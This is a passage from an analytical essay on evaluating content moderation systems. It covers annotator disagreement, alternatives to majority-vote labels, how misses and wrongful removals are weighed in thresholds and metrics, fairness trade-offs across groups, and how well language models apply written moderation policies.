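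Disagreement also tends to concentrate on particular distinctions. HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive. That distinction determines whether a post stays up on a platform that removes hate speech but allows offensive remarks.

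### Carelessness, missing information and different values

Annotators can split on a label even when they share the same values. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement. Annotators may fail to follow the instructions, the instructions may not contain enough information to settle the answer, or the answer may depend on the annotator's own values and beliefs. Retraining or replacing annotators only helps with the first. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) likewise treats inattention and unclear guidelines as noise to fix, and disagreement from personal beliefs as information to keep.

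Random mistakes alone can produce a lot of disagreement. If three annotators agree on which posts should stay up, but each independently presses the wrong button 10% of the time, they will give the same label only when all three are right or all three are wrong. This happens on about 73% of posts, and the other 27% will look disputed. Asking the same people to label the same posts again later can help distinguish mistakes from real differences, because careless annotators will often change their answers, while people with different standards will mostly repeat theirs.

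HateXplain doesn't have repeated answers, but its annotators highlighted the words that led them to their label. If disagreement came from careless reading, people who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators as the number of words both highlighted, divided by the number at least one highlighted. In posts where annotators split between "hate" and "offensive", the overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. This is good evidence that the annotators were reading the posts, though a careful reader can still misunderstand the instructions or press the wrong button. With only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers couldn't tell cultural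 differences from individual ones.

Missing information is harder to separate from values, as a small study of reclaimed slurs illustrates. A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group have taken over as a term of pride or friendship. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. Each person labelled 100 texts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed (the n-word, the f-word or the b-word). They hardly agreed on whether a moderation system should report a text as hate speech if an insider wrote it, scoring between 0.17 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some platforms and researchers recruit insiders because they expect them to agree.

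Some of this disagreement was about what the texts meant. Two readers gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other saw no meaning in it. The annotators also judged texts differently depending on whether they imagined the author as an insider or an outsider, which the text alone often didn't reveal. In a live moderation system, the author's profile or the thread might settle such questions. But in interviews, annotators traced their views to their upbringing and experience with the word, and more context wouldn't remove those differences.

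Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool for rating toxic text. For texts containing the n-word, the average gap between the tool's score and the share of annotators who would report the text was 0.14 when annotators imagined an author outside the Black community and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. In effect, the tool scored these texts as if outsiders had written them. Only six annotators rated this word, and all the study's participants came from networks of people working in AI. The study can't establish what Black users in general think, but it does show that recruiting insiders doesn't guarantee a single answer.

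Software designed to find unreliable annotators can wrongly penalize minority views. According to *NUTMEG* (2025), the usual models of annotator competence treat the consensus as correct, so they rate a minority with a consistent view of its own as incompetent. Its proposed method estimates a separate answer for each group, which keeps disagreement between groups while filtering out noise. This would help where the disagreement is between groups, but it would help less with the reclaimed slurs, because someone who departs from their own group for good reasons could still be treated as noise.

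### When moderators overrule each other

Experienced moderators also disagree, even though they know their community and have more at stake than crowd workers. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of moderation records from 24 subreddits, the topic-based forums that make up Reddit. Of 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, about one in seven were in cases where moderators had taken opposing actions.

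Many of these cases were corrections of crude software. One bot, enforcing a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it included the letters "tren". When a case began with a bot and ended with a human, by far the most common pattern was that the bot removed the comment and the human restored it. The paper reports that bots took part in cases accounting for 46% of the disputed actions, but also that 87% of disputes ran from a bot to a human, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Either way, the one-in-seven figure overstates how often human moderators disagree about what is acceptable. Trolling, harassment and hate speech, where one would expect judgment to matter, did make up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones.

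Alipour and colleagues tested language models on these cases by treating the last action taken in each as the correct answer, which is another way of merging several judgments into one. As some support for this choice, they report that when one human reversed another, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. That is a small advantage in experience, and it doesn't show that the second decision was better. The best model they tested scored 0.61 on cases that humans had decided without dispute and about 0.51 on disputes between humans, where guessing would score about 0.5.

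Those low scores are weak evidence about the models' judgment. Each model saw the comment, the subreddit's description and its rules, but not the conversation, and almost 40% of the comments entered the records because moderators had put a whole thread under review. The text of such a comment may give little indication of why it was removed along with its thread. The 24 subreddits had also volunteered to publish their records, and many were political or controversial, so the rate of disagreement elsewhere on Reddit could be quite different.

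### Who loses the vote

Whether outvoting people does any harm depends partly on whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, examined this with a survey in which 16,221 Americans rated the toxicity of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and said whether each should be removed. Given the same comments, women were predicted to want 33% removed and men 30%. The rate was 39% for Asian respondents and 35% for Black respondents, both higher than for White respondents.

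Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by teams of 20 respondents. For each comment a team had rated, one randomly chosen member decided whether it stayed visible. They measured the percentage by which this lowered the average toxicity of the visible comments, as rated by a particular group. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity as rated by women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

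Groups still benefited unequally when the team resembled the population. Black respondents had the smallest reduction of any racial group under all four realistic teams that Chen and Lee tried, at 10.6 to 13.5%, even though they wanted more removed than White respondents did. This is probably because others often left up the comments that Black respondents found most toxic. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents did worse than others until they made up about 40% of the team. That threshold rose to roughly 70% when panels of five decided by majority. Majority voting makes it harder for a small group to affect the result, since a group that is 10% of the pool will form a majority on fewer than 1% of randomly drawn panels of five.

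These results come from simulations with survey respondents, not measurements of any platform. The sample wasn't nationally representative, the comments were chosen to include many disputed ones, and the majority-vote results rely on a model's estimates of how people would have voted on comments they never saw. The metric also leaves out the effect on people whose comments are removed, so a team that removed everything except the mildest remarks would score very well. The results are good evidence that a team's make-up affects whose complaints it acts on, but they don't show which team moderates best.

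### Scoring against more than one answer

Researchers have worked extensively on alternatives to the majority label. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys more than 110 papers on annotator disagreement, 14 of them on evaluation metrics. The simplest change is to keep every annotator's answer, have the system predict each one separately, and measure an error rate for each annotator. If annotators split three to two in favor of removing a post, the system can get all five answers right by predicting which three voted for removal and which two voted against. If it always predicts the majority answer, it gets the other two wrong, which raises the error rates for those two annotators.

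A second approach is to predict how the votes will divide. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a series of competitions that score such predictions by their distance from the real division. One of the measures adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Take a post that 60% of annotators would remove and 40% would keep:

| Prediction | Distance from the real division | Right by majority vote? |
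|---|---|---|
| 60% remove, 40% keep | 0 | Yes |
| 100% remove, 0% keep | 0.8 | Yes |
| 40% remove, 60% keep | 0.4 | No |

The third prediction is wrong about which side has the majority, yet it scores better than the second, which is right. That makes sense if the purpose is to measure how divided people are, but much less sense if the platform only needs to identify the decision most people would support.

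Muhumuza and colleagues compared both approaches with ordinary majority labels on HateXplain. They trained one version of a language model on majority labels, a second on how the votes were split, and a third on the answers of 106 individual annotators. The third version predicted each annotator's answer and then averaged the predictions.

| | Majority labels | Division of votes | Individual annotators |
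|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Average confidence when wrong on "hate" versus "offensive" | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The researchers conclude that neither alternative solves the problem, and that the remedy has to come earlier, when people label the posts. The first conclusion is too pessimistic. Accuracy still means matching one label per post, so it gives no credit for predicting the minority's answers correctly. Averaging the 106 predictions also merges the separate opinions again just before the test, as the researchers point out. The last row of the table is more encouraging, because it shows that the model trained on individuals was much less confident when it got disputed posts wrong, which would help anyone deciding how far to trust its answers.

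A more serious problem is that predictions tend to be worst for the people this approach is supposed to help. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual annotators' ratings on 46 English datasets. The more often a person disagreed with the other annotators, the less accurate the predictions were for that person. Accuracy was not significantly lower for people who had labelled few items. So collecting more answers from dissenters may not be enough to fix this, although the study compared different people and did not test whether predictions improve when the same person labels more items. It also left out large language models, which had cost too much and done no better in early trials.

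### Choosing a jury

Even if a platform could perfectly predict how people would vote on a post, it would still have to decide whether to remove it. Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning for this step. Their system first learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. Whoever runs it then specifies the makeup of a jury, for instance twelve people, including six women and three Black annotators. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings, and combines the results into a verdict. It can also report each juror's predicted vote and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the outcome.

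The makeup of a jury of annotators can change its verdict. Suppose 20% of annotators belong to the group that a comment is about, and 80% of them would remove it, while only 40% of everyone else would. Across all annotators, 48% favour removal, so the comment stays up. If the group gets half the seats on a jury and opinions within each group stay the same, 60% favour removal and the comment comes down. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in a large existing dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

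Choosing a jury also changes the meaning of accuracy to agreement with the people someone deliberately picked. This is an improvement on majority labels, which also depend on who does the labeling but come from whoever happened to take the job. Gordon and colleagues' system also predicted individual jurors' ratings better than a standard classifier, with an average error of 0.62 rating points against 1.05. But the system only predicts how each juror would rate a comment. The jurors don't read it, hear each other's reasons or reconsider, as people on a real jury would. The findings of Lowmanstone and colleagues also suggest that the predictions will be least accurate for the most unusual jurors.

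There is a reasonable case for keeping majority votes, because they count everyone equally and give the operator no chance to pick a jury that will give the answer it wants. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this danger when they describe their method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". The equality argument is strongest when the voters are the people affected by the result, or a fair sample of them. Crowd workers usually aren't, and even with a fair sample a small group can be outvoted repeatedly, as in Chen and Lee's simulations.

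One could instead give the most weight to the people a comment targets. They are often best placed to recognise an insult, and they bear most of the harm if it stays up. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from these communities, with proper pay and psychological support because they will be reading abuse aimed at them. But community members disagree about reclaimed slurs, so someone still has to choose whose judgment to follow. The person who wrote the comment also has a stake in the decision, and sometimes belongs to the same community.

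How much any vote should count also depends on what the disagreement is about. If people disagree about what "tugeges" meant in February 2025, that is a question of fact, and Kenyans who follow politics online are more likely to know the answer than a random sample of Facebook users. If they agree that it mocked blindly loyal voters but disagree about whether such mockery should stay up during a political dispute, knowing the language won't settle the question. Kikuyu readers, supporters of other parties and the user who wrote the comment could all claim a say. Meta could use jury learning to see how the verdict changes with the number of seats each of them gets, but it would still have to choose those numbers and defend them to the people who lost.

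## How errors are weighed

Systems N, A and B have the same accuracy because each makes 500 errors. N has 500 misses (violations left up), A has 450 wrongful removals and 50 misses, and B has 250 of each. Ranking them as equals assumes that a wrongful removal is as bad as a miss. This is a value judgment, and a platform that chooses its software by accuracy makes it even if no one there has considered it.

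The ranking changes if the errors are weighed differently. If the posts are threats of violence and users can get a wrongly removed post back within an hour, a miss might be five times as bad as a wrongful removal. If they are rude remarks about politicians in the last week of a campaign, a wrongful removal might be five times as bad as a miss. Each total below is the sum of the two kinds of error, weighted by how bad they are, so A's total in the first row is 450 × 1 + 50 × 5 = 700.

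| | System N | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 5, a wrongful removal 1 | 2,500 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Both cost 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| A miss costs 1, a wrongful removal 5 | 500 | 2,300 | 1,500 |

A is the best system in the first row and the worst in the last. In the last row, the platform would do better with N, which removes nothing. The three systems make the same number of errors, so their order depends only on which kind of error is worse. When systems make different numbers of errors, their order also depends on how much worse that kind is.

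Accuracy, which counts a miss and a false alarm equally, is the usual choice of metric. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check which metrics appeared in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common at both ICML, a general machine learning conference, and FAccT, which is about fairness and accountability. The paper illustrates what equal weighting can imply with prostate cancer screening, where a miss may lead to death and a false alarm to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Treatment can cause the same side effect in men who do have cancer, so the extra harm of missing their cancer is the harm of death minus that of the side effect. If that equals the harm of a false alarm, the side effect must be half as bad as dying.

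### From a probability to a decision

Many classifiers produce a probability for each post, and the platform removes posts above some threshold. The costs determine where the threshold should be. Suppose a post has probability p of being a violation, a wrongful removal costs c_FP and a miss costs c_FN. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Removal is the cheaper option when p × c_FN is greater than (1 − p) × c_FP, which rearranges to

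p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed violation does 5 units of harm and a wrongful removal does 1, the platform should remove any post with a probability above 1/6 of breaking the rules. If those values are swapped, the threshold is 5/6. A post with a 30% probability should be removed in the first case, because the expected harm is 0.7 if it is removed and 1.5 if it stays up. In the second case it should stay up, because the expected harm is 3.5 if it is removed and 0.3 if it isn't.

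With a threshold of 1/6, the platform knowingly removes posts that are probably acceptable. Seven in ten of the posts scored at 30% break no rule, and the people who wrote them could fairly complain. But some institutions have good reason to accept more errors of one kind in order to make fewer of another. Douglas points out in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks so as to miss as few as possible, while courts let some guilty people go so as to convict fewer innocent ones. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. If this is taken literally to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%.

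The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 30% of the posts scored at 30% are violations. If only 10% of them are, removing one has an expected loss of 0.9 and leaving it up has an expected loss of 0.5, so a platform with a threshold of 1/6 makes the wrong choice by its own standards. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) similarly says that the common threshold of 1/2 is well motivated if both kinds of error have equal losses and the prediction model is correctly specified.

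F1 also weights misses against wrongful removals, though less obviously. It equals 2TP divided by the sum of all violations and all removed posts. Removing one more post that has probability p of being a violation adds 2p to the top of this fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom. That raises F1 whenever 2p is greater than the current F1, so the break-even probability is half of F1. For System B, with an F1 of 0.50, it is 0.25, the right threshold for someone who thinks a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful removal. For System A, with an F1 of 0.64, it is 0.32, which corresponds to a miss being about 2.1 times as bad. If B removes 100 more posts, of which 30 are violations, its F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.51, while its accuracy falls from 95% to 94.6%.

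Under F1, therefore, a wrongful removal never counts for more than a miss, and the weight of a miss shrinks as the system improves. It is hard to think of a moral reason for that. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, recommends F1 for data in which one class is rare and calls the reasons for choosing it "purely epistemic", meaning they concern knowledge alone. F1 does expose the failings of a system like N, whose accuracy score is misleadingly high. But anyone who picks the system with the highest F1 also accepts F1's relative weighting of the two errors, and a platform that worries more about silencing people should not accept that weighting.

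A platform may not know exactly how to weigh misses against wrongful removals. Flores and colleagues recommend measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise). Up to a constant factor, it equals the average loss over every possible weighting of the two errors, assuming that the threshold always matches the weighting. Medical statisticians have objected that this includes weightings no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues answer by averaging over a plausible range only. A platform that is sure only that a miss is between two and ten times as bad as a wrongful removal would average over thresholds from 1/11 to 1/3. Choosing the range is still a value judgment, but people who disagree about the exact ratio may be able to agree on a range.

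### Similar scores, different mistakes

Two systems can also differ in this way when they predict how people react to wrongdoing. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) presents NormReact, a dataset of 450 scenarios in which someone breaks an everyday norm, such as by taking credit for a coworker's work. The researchers asked 871 people how the norm-breaker and observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. The observers were close friends and family, looser acquaintances such as coworkers, or strangers. The researchers scored six language models' answers to the same questions against the majority view of the human raters.

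For strangers, Claude had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, while Llama had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.96. Their F1 scores were about 0.76 and 0.80, a difference that was not statistically significant. For every 100 cases in which people expected a reaction, Claude missed 27 and predicted about 18 reactions that people did not expect, for a total of about 45 errors. Llama missed 4 and predicted about 43 that people did not expect, for a total of about 47.

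| Cost per 100 expected reactions | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 5, a false alarm 1 | 153 | 63 |
| A miss costs 1, a false alarm 5 | 118 | 220 |

Rai and colleagues read the results as two different social policies, in which Claude is reluctant to recognise that strangers have grounds to react and Llama licenses them to step in too freely. They suggest that future work should weight the two errors differently. The word "licenses" goes a little too far, because a model that predicts anger too often is not giving anyone permission to act on it. The figures seem to come from the questions about emotions, since the models' average F1 for predicting what strangers would do was only 0.48.

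The models also tended to err by predicting sanctions such as gossip, confrontation or avoidance more often than people did. People said they would do nothing in 60% of their answers about strangers, compared with 22% for close friends and family. Some models did move towards inaction for strangers, but the open models overestimated observers' anger by up to 27%. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip towards open confrontation, while people preferred restraint in both cases.

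This bias could distort how errors are weighed. A platform that used such a model to estimate how badly a community would take a post would overstate the harm of leaving it up, set its removal threshold too low and remove too much. The study covers only American norms and one way of wording the prompts, so the size of the bias may differ with other norms or wordings. People also tend to overestimate how often others punish one another. If the raters did too, the models are even further from real life than the comparison suggests.

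### Whether an expert can leave the weighing to others

The idea that a mistake's seriousness affects how much evidence one needs is much older than machine learning. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to weigh errors even when they are only deciding what to believe:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
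3. How strong is enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

One should be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less certainty will do for a batch of belt buckles, because a mistake there would do less harm. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong in a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.

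How errors are weighed also matters when researchers draw conclusions from benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which scores were low. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may pass up policies that would have helped. If they wrongly conclude that prediction works, governments may spend money on algorithms that harm the people they were meant for.

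Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first step, the claim that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but not for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will give one of them the wrong answer. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let each of them decide.

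Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 0.9 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.9, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Rudner's objection seems weak as a claim about belief, because people can be 90% confident of something without first deciding to accept that they are. It is more convincing as a claim about publishing, because a company that releases a model has decided that it has tested the model's probabilities enough, and how much testing is enough depends on what people will do with those probabilities.

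A moderation system has to act on the probabilities it assigns. If a post scores 30%, leaving it up is a decision with its own expected harm, and even holding it for a human reviewer means choosing whether people can see it in the meantime. This is consistent with Jeffrey's view, since he never denied that whoever acts must weigh the errors. The system both assigns the probability, as the scientist does, and acts on it, as the doctor does.

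Critics of Rudner mostly accept his conclusion for decisions of this kind. Wavell grants that ethical considerations sometimes determine whether people accept a hypothesis for social or medical purposes, and denies only that Rudner has shown they do so when the purpose is to advance knowledge. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right about the original argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. According to Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, philosophers generally consider inductive risk the strongest argument that values enter the design of learning algorithms. Sterkenburg thinks some of the other arguments reach their conclusion too quickly, because many design choices are made for reasons of accuracy. The designers of an early network for reading handwritten digits, for example, based its structure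 on what they knew about recognising shapes.

Jeffrey's division of labour is also good practical advice. One model could serve a children's gaming forum with a threshold of 1/6 and a political forum with a threshold of 5/6, just as a doctor and a vet can use the same laboratory report. Sharing a model is harder when developers make one kind of error count for more during training because, as Karaca explains, different weightings produce different models from the same data. A platform with other priorities would have to recalibrate such a model or train a new one. Karaca still agrees with Jeffrey that checking a model's answers against a given set of labels involves no social values.

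The labels are a bigger problem, because people can weigh errors while assigning them, before there is any probability to report. Douglas describes a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. When a slide is ambiguous, someone has to choose which mistake to risk. Calling too few slides cancerous makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak regulation, while calling too many cancerous leads to needless regulation. One industry-sponsored re-examination helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Douglas adds that estimating the uncertainty would not remove the value judgment, since someone must still decide whether the estimate is reliable enough.

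Annotators who label posts are in much the same position as the people reading the slides. If they give authors the benefit of the doubt, as they may have done in the experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues, a model trained on their labels will learn lower probabilities. A platform that then sets its threshold at 5/6 to protect authors counts the same concern twice. To avoid this, it would need to know how its annotators handled doubtful cases, and it can't tell that from the probabilities.

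### Errors that fall on different groups

A weighted total of errors also leaves out who bears them. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 journalists reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The tool's supporters replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that no scoring method can meet both standards except in special cases.

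Suppose a system scores 100 posts from each of two communities, X and Y. It gives each post a score of either 80% or 20%, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in both communities. The platform removes the posts scored at 80%.

| | Community X | Community Y |
|---|---|---|
| Posts scored at 80% | 50, of which 40 are violations | 20, of which 16 are violations |
| Posts scored at 20% | 50, of which 10 are violations | 80, of which 16 are violations |
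| All violations | 50 | 32 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly removed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Violations missed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

A score of 80% means the same thing in both communities, and accuracy is equal. Yet the platform is more than three times as likely to remove an acceptable post in X as in Y, and it misses half of the violations in Y. It could aim for equal error rates instead. If it removed 20% of acceptable posts and missed 20% of violations in both communities, about 35% of its removals in Y would be mistakes, compared with 20% in X.

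The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let x be the average score of a community's acceptable posts and y the average score of its violations. When scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of violations, so

x × (acceptable posts) + y × (violations) = violations

and therefore

x / (1 − y) = violations / acceptable posts

Both sides equal 1 for community X and about 0.47 for community Y. If two communities had the same x and the same y, the left side would be the same for both. The right side would then have to match too, so the communities would have to break the rules equally often. The only exception is a system that gives every acceptable post 0% and every violation 100%. The left side is then 0 divided by 0, which does not constrain the right side.

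Kleinberg and colleagues state their theorem in terms of average scores, which generalise error rates. Three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates: calibration, equal average scores across groups for violations, and equal average scores across groups for acceptable posts. They also prove that all three can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges and moderators as much as to software, so it doesn't support going back to human judgment.

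*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution by showing that a system can keep its scores calibrated and still make decisions with equal error rates, if the decisions meet a separate condition. Its procedure removed the imbalance in error rates from COMPAS's risk classifications while leaving the scores calibrated. In the example above, the platform could remove a random 68% of the posts scored at 80% in community X. In Y it would remove all the posts scored at 80% and a random 8% of those scored at 20%. Both communities would then lose about 14% of their acceptable posts, and about 46% of violations would stay up in each. But errors would rise from 40 to about 54. The platform would also leave up posts in X that it had scored as probable violations while removing posts in Y that it had scored as probably fine.

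Someone who cares only about total harm will reject this arrangement, while someone who thinks innocent people in both communities should run the same risk may accept it. A platform could add a penalty for unequal error rates to its metric, but it must then decide how many extra mistakes to accept in exchange for equal rates. The base rates are also inputs to the mathematics, and they depend on what is counted as a positive. For COMPAS, a "positive" is a person whom the police arrest again, which depends on policing as well as crime. If a slur list counts a community's reclaimed words as violations, that community will seem to break the rules more often than it does.

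### Where the costs come from

One way to weigh errors is to ask people how bad they are. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 160 people about right and wrong machine decisions on hate speech, and about cases in which the machine declined to decide. Participants could answer with numbers as large as they liked, so they could rate one mistake as fifty times as bad as another. Lammerts and colleagues used these ratings, instead of accuracy, to choose between models and to determine when the system should pass a post to a human moderator.

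This is better than assuming all errors are equally bad, but it measures how bad people think the errors are, which may differ from the harm researchers would find by following the people affected after deployment. An average over respondents can also hide sharp differences between them. Someone who has lost an account to a mistaken strike will probably rate the errors differently from someone who has received threats.

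Whoever uses the system often decides how much weight each kind of error gets. In Karaca's main example, a bank trains a model to decide on credit applications. The model can wrongly reject a reliable customer or accept an unreliable one, and the bank weighs these errors according to its attitude to financial risk. A family that can't buy a house because of a mistaken rejection loses far more than the bank does, but the family's loss affects the model only if the bank chooses to count it. A platform likewise decides whether to count its users' losses. Wrongly removing a post does Meta very little harm unless the user leaves or complains, but it may deprive the user of a say in an argument about an election.

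Some moral views can't be expressed as weights on errors. A person may hold that a platform must never remove a lawful political opinion, no matter how much more abuse that would catch. Giving such a removal infinite weight raises the threshold for removal to 100% certainty, and since almost no post is certain to be a violation, the platform would remove almost nothing. Any finite weight would allow the trade that this person rules out. Most people's views on moderation are probably less absolute, and a ratio can fairly summarize how they would trade one error against the other.

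Weighting errors by how bad they are can help moral argument, because people can work backwards from a policy to the weights that would justify it. Suppose a review found that 30% of comments containing "tugeges" demeaned Kikuyu people and the rest were ordinary political mockery. Removing every comment with the word would make sense only if leaving up a demeaning comment were more than 7/3 times as bad as removing an acceptable one. Meta would have to say whether it believes that, and Kenyan users could argue with a stated ratio more easily than with a word list they had never seen.

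One platform could hold that missing a harmful post is five times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one, and another could hold the reverse. The first would remove a post when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 1/6, and the second when it exceeds 5/6. Each could choose the system that performs best under its own weighting. More labelled posts would improve their probability estimates but would not bring the thresholds closer together, because the test data contain no information about which ratio is right. An argument about the ratio would have to be about ethnic violence, elections and free speech.

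## How a moderation score becomes a decision about a post

A threshold determines when a platform acts on a post. Before that, someone has to write a rule and get a model to apply it. Afterwards, someone has to choose the action, what to tell the author, and who hears a complaint. Suppose a Facebook user in Ireland comments that people who vote for a rival party "are cattle and shouldn't have a vote". The comment may go through five steps, each with its own metric.

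| Step | What platforms or researchers usually measure | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | How often people applying it agree | What the policy bans |
| Classifier or language model | Precision, recall, F1 | Whose labels count as correct |
| Action | Posts removed, share removed automatically | The threshold, and whether to remove, demote, label or leave the post |
| Notice | Number of notices in each category | How fully to explain the decision |
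| Appeal | Share of appealed decisions reversed | Who reviews the decision, and whether they can question the policy |

### What the policy counts as harm

The comment compares people to animals and says they should lose the vote, but many hate speech rules protect only certain groups. Twitter's 2022 policy, for example, covered attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or gender. An annotator following that policy would label the comment offensive rather than hateful, and a model that left it up would be marked correct.

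Which posts a platform removes depends on the labels it uses and the rule it applies to them. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 2,030 memes from a widely used benchmark that divides memes only into hateful and not hateful. The new labels separated incivility, a rude or dismissive tone, from intolerance, content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice or calls for segregation. Under these labels, 31% of the memes were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were only uncivil, 6% were only intolerant, and half were neither. With the same annotations, a platform that removed only memes that were both would take down 31% of the collection, while one that removed memes that were at least one would take down 50%.

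The benchmark's original "hateful" label matched the new intolerance label on 89% of memes, but it covered some forms of intolerance much better than others. It applied to 92% of the racist memes but only 35% of the politically intolerant ones, which deny the legitimacy of opposing views or call for the elimination of political actors. The label also applied to 35% of all the memes, so political intolerance made no difference to whether a meme got it. A model could therefore ignore political intolerance without lowering its score. This finding rests on just 63 memes, and the two expert annotators agreed with each other much more than with the third, a trained non-expert.

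Herrmann and colleagues accept that a platform may have good reasons to focus on attacks on identity, but they call this a governance decision that it should make consciously. In Europe, platforms mostly make this decision themselves. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' terms and conditions rather than removing content reported as illegal.

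### Following a policy and having the right one

A conventional classifier learns its rule from labelled examples, so a platform that changes its policy must get new labels and retrain the model. A language model can instead receive the policy along with the post. The operator writes the rule in ordinary language, adds the comment about cattle, and asks whether the comment breaks the rule. The operator can change the policy by editing the written rule, so the same model could serve both a forum that bans abuse of political opponents and one that allows it.

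This works only if the model applies the policy it receives rather than its own general idea of harmful content. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested four models with three narrow criteria, one at a time. The appearance criterion covers offensive wording, the intention criterion covers an author's support for harm, and the demonstration criterion covers instructions or details that someone could copy. Llama 3.1, one of the four models, flagged the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" under both the intention and demonstration criteria, although it violates only the intention criterion because it contains no instructions.

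On Toxic-Chat, a benchmark of real conversations with chatbots, the four models matched the original labels 90 to 94% of the time. But where the intention and demonstration criteria called for different answers, the models got both answers right in 6 to 17% of cases. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the time. The models did worse because they often gave the same answer under both criteria, so one of the two had to be wrong.

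The reference answers in this test are approximate. Another language model scored each text on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. When five people checked 200 examples, their majority view matched the labels 84% of the time for intention and 98% for demonstration. Errors at that rate are far too few to explain the models' results. The most recent model in the study was GPT-5.2, so newer models may do better.

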